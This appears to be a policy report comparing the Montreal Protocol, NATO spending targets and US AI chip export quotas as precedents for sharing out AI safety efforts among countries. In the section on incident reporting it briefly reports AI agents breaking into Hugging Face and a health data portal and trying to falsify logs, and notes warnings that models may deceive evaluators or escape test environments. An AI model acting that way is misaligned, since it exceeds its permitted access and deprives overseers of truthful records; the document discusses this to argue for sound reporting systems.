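The original treaty banned imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined. *Article 4* in the Ozone Secretariat's text now also bans exports to those countries and imports of products containing the substances. The NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019) reproduces the list of products that the parties adopted in 1991, which includes aerosols, insulation boards, pipe covers, refrigerators and vehicle air conditioners. The parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, and gave up because customs officers had no practical way to identify them.

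Before the export ban covered every substance, another rule removed the incentive to sell CFCs to non-members. Since 1993, a party may no longer subtract exports to non-members when it calculates its consumption. If it makes 100 tonnes and exports 30 to a non-member, its consumption counts as 100 tonnes, not 70.

These rules change the incentive to free-ride. In the earlier example with ten countries, each was 2 better off carrying on than holding back. Suppose each member's trade ban makes an outsider 0.4 worse off. With four members, an outsider loses 1.6, which is less than the 2 it gains by carrying on, so it is still better off staying out. With six members, it loses 2.4 and is better off joining. The first members therefore need other reasons to join, but once enough have done so, it is in the others' interest to join too.

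Brack notes in a chapter on the treaty's trade rules that negotiators later disagreed about whether it had mattered more to get as many countries as possible to join or to stop producers from moving to countries without limits. The rules serve both aims. They also exempt non-members that obey the limits and report their data, which makes it harder to dismiss the rules as punishment for not signing.

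It is difficult to measure how many countries joined because of the threat of trade restrictions. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, before the ban on products had to take effect, which is consistent with the threat having worked. China and India joined at about the same time, soon after the parties had created the Multilateral Fund. Most developing countries faced the trade restrictions and the offer of funding together, so we can't tell from their decisions which one persuaded them.

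A country that has not accepted the limits on a substance counts as a non-member for that substance, so each amendment renews the pressure to join. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. The other 22, which include Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine, can stay out for several more years without losing access to members' HFCs, because the amendment's trade bans begin only in 2033.

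### CFC-11 in the air

By 2010 every country had agreed to stop making CFC-11 for ordinary uses, and national reports put production at or near zero. The gas was still leaking from old foam and refrigerators, but that leakage should have declined slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that worldwide emissions had instead risen since 2012.

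Scientists estimated releases of CFC-11 from the rate at which it was disappearing from the air. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys a small, fairly predictable share of the gas every year. In invented round numbers, if the air holds 5,500 units and sunlight destroys 100 a year, the total should fall by 100 without new releases. If it falls by only 45, releases were 55. If the fall then slows to 30, releases have grown to 70, regardless of what governments have reported.

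Montzka and his colleagues put the real increase in CFC-11 emissions at about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, a rise of roughly a quarter. Old foam could not easily account for a sudden jump, so new production was the most likely explanation. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

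In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the gas. When the wind blew from eastern China, the instruments recorded more of it than before. The team attributed an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60% of the worldwide rise, to that region, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because much of the world had no station close enough. Production must have been much larger than the extra emissions, since most of the gas stays in new foam for years. The treaty's technical panel estimated production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year.

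China inspected foam factories and shut down some illegal producers, though it reported finding far smaller amounts than the scientists had inferred. By 2019 worldwide emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year from their recent peak, and emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The parties did not formally declare China in breach. Public evidence and diplomatic pressure seem to have been enough, at least for a government that cared about its standing and had alternatives to offer its foam makers.

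The treaty's own checks had missed the problem because companies that make a banned gas illegally don't report it, and their governments may not know. Scientists found it because they had been measuring the air for decades, independently of those checks. Even so, they didn't publish the increase until about six years after it began.

A similar dispute continues over HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22 that traps more than 14,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Air measurements do not match the emissions that countries report. Such discrepancies were among the more contentious issues at the 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) records that the parties adopted decisions on HFC-23 and on better regional monitoring. Experts have assessed ten possible sites for new monitoring stations, according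 to the Environmental Investigation Agency. More stations would help most with locating the source of a discrepancy, since the existing network is already good at detecting that one exists.

### Design and luck

The treaty had several advantages that its negotiators did not create. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, much as few firms make advanced AI chips today, so governments had few factories to control. The harm was also easy to explain to voters in rich countries, because less ozone meant more skin cancer. Chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

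The treaty helped to bring about substitutes for CFCs, so their availability was not just a third piece of luck. DuPont, the largest producer, had scaled back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it as limits approached. Once every competitor faced the same deadline, a company could invest in a more expensive product without cheap CFCs undercutting it. The companies that would lose CFC sales were also well placed to supply the substitutes, which weakened their opposition.

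The schedules show the limits of this argument. Governments set the earliest end dates where replacements were coming and allowed exceptions where they weren't, such as for certain uses of methyl bromide and for servicing old equipment. The Kigali Amendment stops at cuts of 80 to 85%. A deadline can speed up the development of a substitute that chemists already have some idea how to make, but there is little sign that the parties would have accepted a deadline without the prospect of a substitute.

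The treaty's design mattered more for membership and for what happened outside the rich countries. Cheap substitutes alone would not have paid for new factories in developing countries, and a visible ozone hole did not stop foam makers from using CFC-11 when it saved them money. The trade bans, the fund and the extra ten years to comply gave governments that had done little harm a reason to accept binding limits. Still, the bans were practical only because the gases were in a few recognisable products. A similar ban under Kyoto would have had to cover almost everything a country makes with fossil fuels.

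The protocol has also cut greenhouse gas emissions. Montzka (2012) cites an estimate that by 2010 it was avoiding the equivalent of about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around five times Kyoto's annual target. The estimate assumes that CFC use would otherwise have kept growing, so it includes any cuts that governments and companies would have made without a treaty.

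## Spending targets in NATO and proposals for AI safety

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol is measured in tonnes of gas, which factories and customs offices can record. Military strength has no such unit, so the members of the NATO alliance (the United States, Canada and 30 European countries) each promise to spend a certain share of their GDP on defence. AI safety has no agreed unit either, which makes NATO a useful precedent for a shared safety effort.

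NATO sets every ally the same minimum percentage of national income to spend, and if one falls short, the others don't have to make up the difference. These targets don't divide a fixed total among the allies, but the alliance does divide the small common funds that pay for joint operations and its command structure. The funds came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A formula based on national income assigns the United States 14.9% of them, or about €685 million, which is roughly a thousandth of what it spends on its own forces.

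### From 2% to 5%

NATO defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence. Heads of government adopted it at the 2014 summit in Wales, after Russia annexed Crimea, and added that at least 20% of each defence budget should go to major equipment. They promised only to "aim to move towards" 2% within a decade. The defence publisher Janes points out that a country making any increase was therefore technically in compliance.

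In June 2025 the allies replaced their 2014 pledge with a commitment to spend 5% of GDP by 2035. Under NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), at least 3.5% must go to core defence, and up to 1.5% may cover wider security, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Allies also agreed to submit annual plans showing a "credible, incremental path" to the 3.5%, which the 2014 pledge had not required, and to review the arrangement in 2029.

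The declaration sets no penalty for missing the target and no reference points for the years in between. A country that spent 2% in 2025 and raised its share by the same amount each year would reach 2.6% by the 2029 review, but its government could also submit a plan that leaves most of the increase to the 2030s. France aims for about 2.5% by the end of the decade, while equal annual increases from its 2025 level would bring it to nearly 2.8%.

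The number of allies spending at least 2% of GDP on defence rose slowly at first, then sharply. The counts for 2014 and 2022 come from CSIS. NATO's annual report, published in March 2026, said every ally had reported at least 2% for 2025. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) reports that three had fallen below 2% by July, after official spending data replaced the allies' plans. These figures exclude Iceland, which has no armed forces.

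| Year | Allies at 2% or more |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 27 |
| 2022 | 7 of 29 |
| 2025, as first reported | 31 of 31 |
| 2025, as revised | 28 of 31 |
| 2026, estimated | 30 of 31 |

Five allies are set to exceed the new 3.5% target in 2026, according to ICDS: Greece at 3.65%, Poland at 4.68%, and the three Baltic states at between 4.9% and 5.3%. The United States, at a little over 3%, is not among them. Ten allies are only slightly above 2%, and Slovenia is below it at 1.61%. The 2026 figures are estimates, and Czechia may also fall below 2%. Its prime minister, Andrej Babiš, has said it will probably miss 2% again, according to ČT24's *Rutte potvrdil, že Česko loni nesplnilo závazek dávat na obranu dvě procenta*.

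The European allies and Canada will together spend about $634 billion in 2026, or 2.53% of their GDP. At 3.5%, the target they have nine years to meet, they would spend about $877 billion, or some $240 billion more a year.

### Spain's exception

Spain refused the new target. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez secured an exception that caps Spanish defence spending at about 2.1% of GDP, according to CEPA's *European NATO's Warriors and Peaceniks*. If NATO had a fixed total to divide, other allies would have had to take on Spain's part, but its uniform floor doesn't require them to. The difference between 2.1% and 3.5% of Spain's GDP is about €25 billion a year, which no ally has promised to spend.

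Spain defends its record by arguing that spending is the wrong measure of an ally's contribution. The Government of Spain's *Spain in NATO* (2026) says the country meets more of its NATO capability targets (the forces and equipment the alliance asks each member to provide) than the average for European allies and Canada. It also has more troops deployed abroad on the alliance's eastern flank than any other ally. Its defence spending rose from 0.9% of GDP in 2018 to 2% in 2025.

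Spain's government adds that spending 5% of GDP would require up to €780 billion over ten years, at the expense of the welfare state. That figure looks inflated. Spain's 2% comes to €35.4 billion in 2026, so moving to 5% immediately and staying there for a decade would cost about €530 billion more at today's GDP, and a gradual rise would cost far less. Growth would raise the total somewhat, but the €780 billion probably includes money that Spain would spend on defence anyway.

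Its argument about capabilities is harder to dismiss, even though it comes from a government that saves money if others accept it.

### What raised spending

Annual publication of spending figures is the easiest explanation to rule out as the main cause of higher defence spending. NATO has published comparable figures since 1963, including during the deep cuts after the Cold War. Governments stayed behind for years even though the figures showed it.

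The 2014 pledge had a little more effect. European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33% after inflation between 2014 and 2022, or about 3.6% a year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they raised it by another 54% in three years, or about 15% a year. The same pledge was in force in both periods, so something else must explain why spending grew about four times as fast in the second.

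The war fits both when and where spending rose. The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) finds some of the largest increases in Poland, the Baltic states, Norway and Denmark. All allies had signed the same pledge and saw the same league table, so these do not by themselves explain why spending rose so much in countries near Russia.

US pressure explains the new target better than it explains the money already spent. Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035* reports that Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the allies would never have agreed to 5% without President Trump, though Rutte had reason to flatter Trump. OSW, a Polish research institute, describes the number as a compromise between US pressure, what European governments could afford, and what NATO's military planning required. The target dates from June 2025, so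 it cannot have caused the spending increases of 2023 and 2024.

Still, the pledge seems to have mattered for the lowest spenders. Twelve EU members reported spending between 2.00% and 2.06% of GDP for 2025, according to figures in Euronews (2026). If governments had been responding only to the threat, their spending would have been more spread out. The war explains why Poland spends over 4%, but without the pledge Portugal would probably spend less than 2.0%, say 1.7%. The target alone was evidently not enough, though, because many of these countries reached 2% only in the first year of Trump's second term, eleven years after they had promised to move towards it.

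The United States now unofficially enforces the target. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised allies without a credible path to meeting it, announced a six-month review of US forces in Europe, and said that US "annual NATO dues" would depend on what others spent. Such threats can move governments, but they depend on who is in office and whom they like. Babiš told an interviewer that as a "Trumpist" he ought to have an advantage despite missing 2%.

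### What a spending figure hides

An input measure counts what a country puts in, such as money or staff. An output measure counts what the country produces with them, such as trained brigades. An outcome measure tracks the intended result, which for NATO is that nobody attacks. NATO's spending percentages are input measures. Governments like them because they are available every year in one unit and parliaments vote on the underlying budgets.

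The first weakness of spending targets is that countries can relabel other spending to meet them. Slovenia originally reported spending just over 2% of GDP on defence in 2025. Rutte then wrote to its former prime minister, Robert Golob, that the figure included projects outside the agreed definition of core defence. Without them Slovenia had spent about 1.6%, or €300 million too little, according to Republika, a North Macedonian news site. Albania and Czechia also fell below 2% on review. *Rutte skritizoval štáty ktoré nedali vlani na obranu aspoň 2 % HDP*, from TASR, reports that the three countries were $800 million short between them. That is tiny compared with the $571 billion that the European allies and Canada spent. More importantly, two of the twelve EU countries that had appeared to be just above 2% were actually below it.

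NATO caught these cases because it has a detailed definition, though someone has to check that countries follow each rule in it. Military pensions count and civil defence does not (NATO, 2026). Police and coast guards count only in proportion to the members a government has trained and equipped as a military force and could realistically send abroad.

The 1.5% for wider security will be much harder to enforce. It covers infrastructure, civil preparedness, innovation and industry, and NATO leaves it out of its official figures. A government that was already going to strengthen a bridge or replace a hospital's computers can label the work resilience and move closer to its target without changing its plans.

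Even honestly reported spending is a poor measure of results. If the price of 100 aircraft rises by 20%, from €10 billion to €12 billion, a country that buys them appears to have made a much greater effort but gets the same number of aircraft. This is roughly what has happened since 2022, when weapons prices began rising twice as fast as those of other manufactured goods, according to the Spanish government. Prices have risen partly because countries are buying weapons faster than factories can produce them. A spending target can therefore raise prices, and the higher spending that results makes the target look successful.

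Without the 20% rule for equipment, a country could reach its spending target through salaries and pensions alone. Equipment rose from an average of 13% of allied defence budgets in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025. But the rule, like the spending target, measures only inputs. Norway spends more than 3% of its GDP on defence and is the only ally set to miss the equipment rule in 2026, and neither fact shows how well it could defend itself.

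Capability targets come closer to measuring output than spending targets do. But NATO keeps the detailed targets and its assessments of each country confidential, so voters cannot check Spain's claim that it performs better than its spending suggests. The spending figures are public but easy to game. A safety target for AI would have the same problem, because some results of testing dangerous models are themselves dangerous to publish.

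### Candidates for an AI safety target

Four measures are the most obvious candidates for a shared safety target. Each could serve as a minimum, but they would place the burden on different countries. Frontier models here are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

| Measure | Kind | Who would report it | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of AI research spending | Input | Companies and public funders | Relabel ordinary research as safety |
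| Public testing capacity | Input | Governments | Count staff or chips that never test a frontier model |
| Share of frontier models tested by outsiders | Output | Developers, confirmed by the testers | Allow only brief or shallow tests |
| Serious incidents reported | A partial view of outcomes | Developers, then governments | Stay silent |

The best-known spending proposal comes from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, they called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The proposal does not assign anything to countries.

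A company could report spending one third of its AI research budget on safety without doing any new safety work. Suppose it spends 1,000 units on AI research, 100 of them on safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and less likely to cause harm, so the company relabels 200 units of that work as safety and reports 30%. It then moves 100 units of computing costs from research to operations in its accounts. Its reported safety spending is now 300 of 900 units, or one third. Auditors would need a definition of safety spending at least as detailed as NATO's definition of defence spending, but researchers disagree about which work makes AI safer.

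If the one-third rule were used to set national contributions, countries would pay in proportion to their AI activity. If companies and funders in one country spend 30 billion on AI research and those in another spend 30 million, the first country would owe 10 billion and the second 10 million. This seems fairer than a percentage of GDP, which would charge a rich country with no AI developers for a risk it does little to create. But nearly all the obligations would fall on the few countries with leading developers, especially the United States and China, and other countries could not make either accept them by outvoting it. A company with laboratories in several countries could also choose where to record its research spending.

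Public testing capacity means the staff, computing power and secure facilities that governments use to examine AI models. Parliaments approve these budgets, so outsiders can check the totals. But a government could meet a spending target without doing more testing. For example, a ministry could transfer fifty people from its cybersecurity agency to a new testing unit and report fifty testers, even if no developer gives them access to a model.

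Of the four measures, testing capacity would be the simplest to divide, because countries could fund it as NATO funds its command structure. Suppose ten countries agree on a joint testing fund of 500 million a year and divide it by national income. A country with 15% of their combined income would owe 75 million a year. Because the shares add up to the full amount, there is no ambition gap, and a missed payment is visible within months. The fund would still need a right to test, which countries that host developers would have to grant. For them, this may be a larger concession than the money.

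The share of frontier models that outsiders have tested is a more direct measure of what the spending is meant to achieve, but it depends on what counts as a test. A developer that gives an evaluator two days with a finished model would report 100%, and so would one that admits evaluators for months during training. Developers could also keep a model out of the count by calling it an update to an older one.

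American and Chinese practices would be hard to measure on one scale. The tech analyst Poe Zhao explains in an interview with The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, has proposed such a role, with the same access as employees, though US regulation does not require it. If a Chinese regulator inspects one model before launch and a private firm tests an American one, the two governments would have to agree on whether both count toward a shared target.

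A count of tested models would also leave out some risks. Chinese official guidance now warns that models may deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), others can download and modify the model, and a test of the original does not cover the modified version.

Of the four, only incident reports are based on harm. They make a poor target because a higher number can mean either more incidents or more complete reporting. Suppose one country has 50 serious incidents and reports 40 of them, while another has 80 and reports 4. The second would look ten times safer. A ceiling on reported incidents would reward it for underreporting, and countries could meet a minimum number of reports by filing trivial ones.

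It would make more sense to require every country to have a reporting system and measure how often it fails. Victims can independently check these systems, much as air measurements provided a check for CFC-11. According to VOA, in 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. The agents ran on OpenAI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a victim discovers an incident that the developer's government never reported, the reporting system has failed, regardless of its annual total.

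The joint fund looks like the most workable starting point, provided it comes with access to models. A target of one third of research spending would raise far more money, but an auditor would struggle to tell whether anyone had met it. Reporting duties should be the same for every country that hosts developers, since dividing them would gain nothing. Other proposals would limit compute directly. Compute is easier to count than safety, but limiting it would require much more of governments.

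### Institutes, a dialogue and no divided target

Governments already cooperate on AI safety, but none of their arrangements sets a shared target and divides it among countries.

The most technical cooperation is between public testing institutes. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and a year later ten members held the first meeting of an international network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several institutes have since tested the same models together to compare their methods. Any target based on testing would need this kind of cooperation, because a claim that a model has been tested means little until two institutes can examine the same model and get similar results.

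The institutes have also moved away from the word "safety". In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network now describes its field as the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI. It does not include China, and it does not require members to commit a set budget, number of testers or number of tests.

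During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published nearly the same text but gave the dialogue different names. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

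Both governments will need domestic procedures in place before the incident channel can be of much use. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the task. One likely reason for notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

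In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would touch on two of the four measures, testing and incidents, but only through sharing information.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.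 The first commitment would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In Xinhua's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work in practice. NATO's 2014 pledge was also vague, but it was written down and included a number that the allies could later be held to.

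The United States and China seem unlikely to agree on a binding target. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and days earlier his administration had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks that September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

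## United States country quotas for AI chips

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set limits on how much AI compute most other countries could buy. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, is probably the closest any government has come to assigning compute to countries. Those countries had not agreed to the limits, which did not divide any shared target. The rule relied on export control, the body of law under which the US government licenses sales of sensitive goods abroad. These controls could reach nearly every advanced AI chip, including those made in Taiwan, because manufacturers depend on American technology. The bureau abandoned the rule before its main requirements took effect.

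### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could generally keep buying the chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Every other country got a cap on how many of these chips it could import. *The Final Countdown* (Zipp, 2025) puts the number of capped countries at around 150.

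The bureau chose the 18 countries because their governments had measures to stop chips from being passed on, and because it expected their companies to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. The choice split existing alliances, leaving 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32 in the capped group, including Poland, Portugal and Greece.

### From processing units to chips

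The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each, and the conversions below use that rounded figure.

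Each capped country could receive 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 H100s

Most chips rated below 4,800 did not count toward the quota, so a country could in principle have reached the same total computing power with weaker chips, though it would have spent more on electricity and wiring.

Like FLOP/s, TPP measures speed, so the cap could slow a large training run but not prevent it. At 40% of their rated speed, 49,400 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The rule restricted exports of a model's weights once its training reached that amount. A developer that gathered most of its country's chips in one place could therefore have trained such a model. The bureau expected the leading companies to use far larger clusters by the end of the decade.

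Every capped country got the same chip quota, whatever its population or wealth. The quota allowed one H100 for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. A uniform quota suits a government acting alone because it requires no data or negotiation, but India seems very unlikely to accept one in a treaty.

### Ways to exceed the cap

The rule gave countries and companies several ways to get more chips:

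| Route | Limit (million TPP) | H100s | Uses up the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cap, 2025–2027 | 790 per country | 49,400 | Yes |
| Cap after government assurances | Up to 1,580 per country | 98,800 | Yes |
| Small orders | 26.9 per customer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Approved national company, early 2025 | 633 per company per country | 39,600 | No |
| Approved national company, 2027 | 5,064 per company per country | 316,500 | No |

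A government could raise its cap by up to 100% by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The official list of such governments, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), had no entries.

Small orders needed no licence, and the bureau planned to count only licensed chips toward a country's cap. Thirty customers each ordering the maximum allowed without a licence would have brought in more in one year than the cap allowed in three. The small-order limit applied to the parent company, so a firm could not raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries.

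Approved companies could obtain many more chips. A company from a capped country could apply for approval if it met strict security standards and its government had an arrangement with the United States. By 2027, three such companies could together have held about 950,000 H100s in one country, 19 times that country's cap. The bureau set these allowances to keep each company's computing capacity about a year behind what was needed to train the most advanced models.

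Companies from the United States and the 18 exempt countries could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. They could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside these 19 countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's entire cap.

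A country's access therefore depended less on its cap than on whether its companies won approval and whether American companies chose to build there. The bureau said it wanted the caps to push companies to apply for approval. The caps make sense as an incentive to accept American security rules, but they limited national compute only very loosely.

### Counting licences

Sellers had to file a separate application for each capped country, with a purchase order and the total TPP. The bureau would publish running totals of what it had licensed and refuse further applications once a country reached its cap. Licences generally lasted one year, which discouraged buyers from reserving chips they did not yet need.

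The cap was meant to limit the chips installed in a country, but licences measure this imperfectly. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, so countries that had bought early kept their lead. The bureau could subtract chips that broke, went missing or left the country, but only if it learned of the loss. The rule was also unclear about the period the cap covered. In one passage of the rule's explanation, the bureau adds up licences "in a given calendar year", but in the legal text it adds them up from 2025 onward. If the cap was annual, a country could have received about 148,000 H100s over three years instead of 49,400.

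The bureau demanded better data from approved companies. Every February and August, they had to report the chips at each facility and account for losses. The bureau could audit them and withdraw their approval. The reports resemble the yearly emissions inventories that EU states submit, except that private companies submit them to a foreign government.

### Reasons and objections

The bureau set the caps mainly to curb smuggling and resale. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not legally import. Capping each country's chips would limit how many could be smuggled or resold abroad. The bureau also argued that a slower spread would leave time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the next. The caps would limit hardware, but people in capped countries could still use the most advanced models over the internet.

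Chip makers and some allies criticized the controls. According to Zipp, a major chip maker called them "misguided". Nvidia warned that they would weaken American companies' position abroad. The European Commission objected to limits on only some EU members and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The limits would also have been hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, in which a company can normally move equipment from Germany to Poland without permission.

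The smuggling argument is strong for countries where smugglers already operated, but a uniform cap on about 150 countries was a blunt response to smuggling. The cap would probably have made no difference to many of them, because nobody planned to install 49,400 H100s there by 2027. It would have mattered most to the few countries that planned to install many chips, and they had the most reason to bargain or look for another supplier.

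Days before companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Because the bureau never applied the caps, nobody knows whether its counting would have worked.

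### Separate deals and a ratio for China

The administration then negotiated with individual countries. In May 2025 press reports described a preliminary deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Even if a GB300 were only twice as powerful as an H100, either company's full allowance would exceed the old cap for a whole country. Negotiation favours buyers with money and political influence, and a small country without either can't easily find out what it might have been offered.

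Until January 2026, the US government normally refused to license advanced chips for China. New terms in the Federal Register (2026) allow case-by-case decisions on Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The seller must show that the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all units of a given chip exported to China and Macau is at most half the combined TPP of the units US customers have received since that chip went on sale.

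If American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. That is about 8 billion TPP, ten times what the Diffusion rule would have allowed Poland over three years without special approvals. The ratio is an upper limit, and the bureau can refuse any application. Sellers must also show that exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.

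A cap set as a ratio of American purchases rises with them, so unlike a fixed number, it does not need rewriting as the market grows. It also keeps China's supply of each chip model below that of the United States. But it applies to each model separately, so it does not limit China's total compute, which includes Chinese-made chips. The seller provides the sales figures, though the bureau says it will routinely check such claims.

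An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The terms limit both TPP and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The bandwidth limit corrects a weakness in TPP as a unit. The H100 and H200 have about the same TPP, but the H200's faster memory lets it run large models more quickly, so 1,000 H200s are more useful than their total TPP indicates.

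### Chips rented across borders

A company that cannot import chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre abroad. The January 2026 terms partly addressed this by requiring sellers to list remote users from China and seven other places, but they did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owned in a country such as Malaysia.

On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule aimed at such rentals, with a particular focus on third-party data centres (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It took effect three days later (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP, or about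 750 H100s.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts to provide such access, its owner or operator needs permission. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large job among sites that share workloads, or by renting through an intermediary. Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to tell them, the government will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

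The new rule sets no national caps, but it requires licences to export advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. About 40 countries were already subject to this requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to the five will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in these five countries if they report every month, so American cloud companies again have easier access than local ones.

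### Whose compute is it?

Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s, or 160 million TPP, in a Malaysian data centre whose owner is based in Singapore.

| Basis for counting | Country that the chips count towards |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Malaysia |
| Where their owner is based | Singapore |
| Where their user is based | China |

The Diffusion rule would have counted licensed chips towards Malaysia's cap, using up a fifth of it, even though Malaysians were not using them. Under the November 2026 rule, this rental needs a licence because of where the user is headquartered. A chip's location matters for inspections and the risk of theft, while its user matters if the worry is what someone will do with the computing power. If governments that had agreed on limits counted chips on different bases, they could count the same chips three times or not at all.

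Counting by user is the most relevant method for security and the hardest to carry out. Chips stay in a building for years, but a data centre can change its customers within hours, and only its own records show who they are. The American threshold also measures available computing speed, not total use. A company that rents 700 H100s all year stays below the threshold but uses about 6.1 million chip-hours, more than the 5 million or so used by a company that rents 7,000 for a month and needs a licence. A company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites without reaching the threshold at any of them. This arrangement would make it awkward to train one large model but would be adequate for running ten copies of an existing one.

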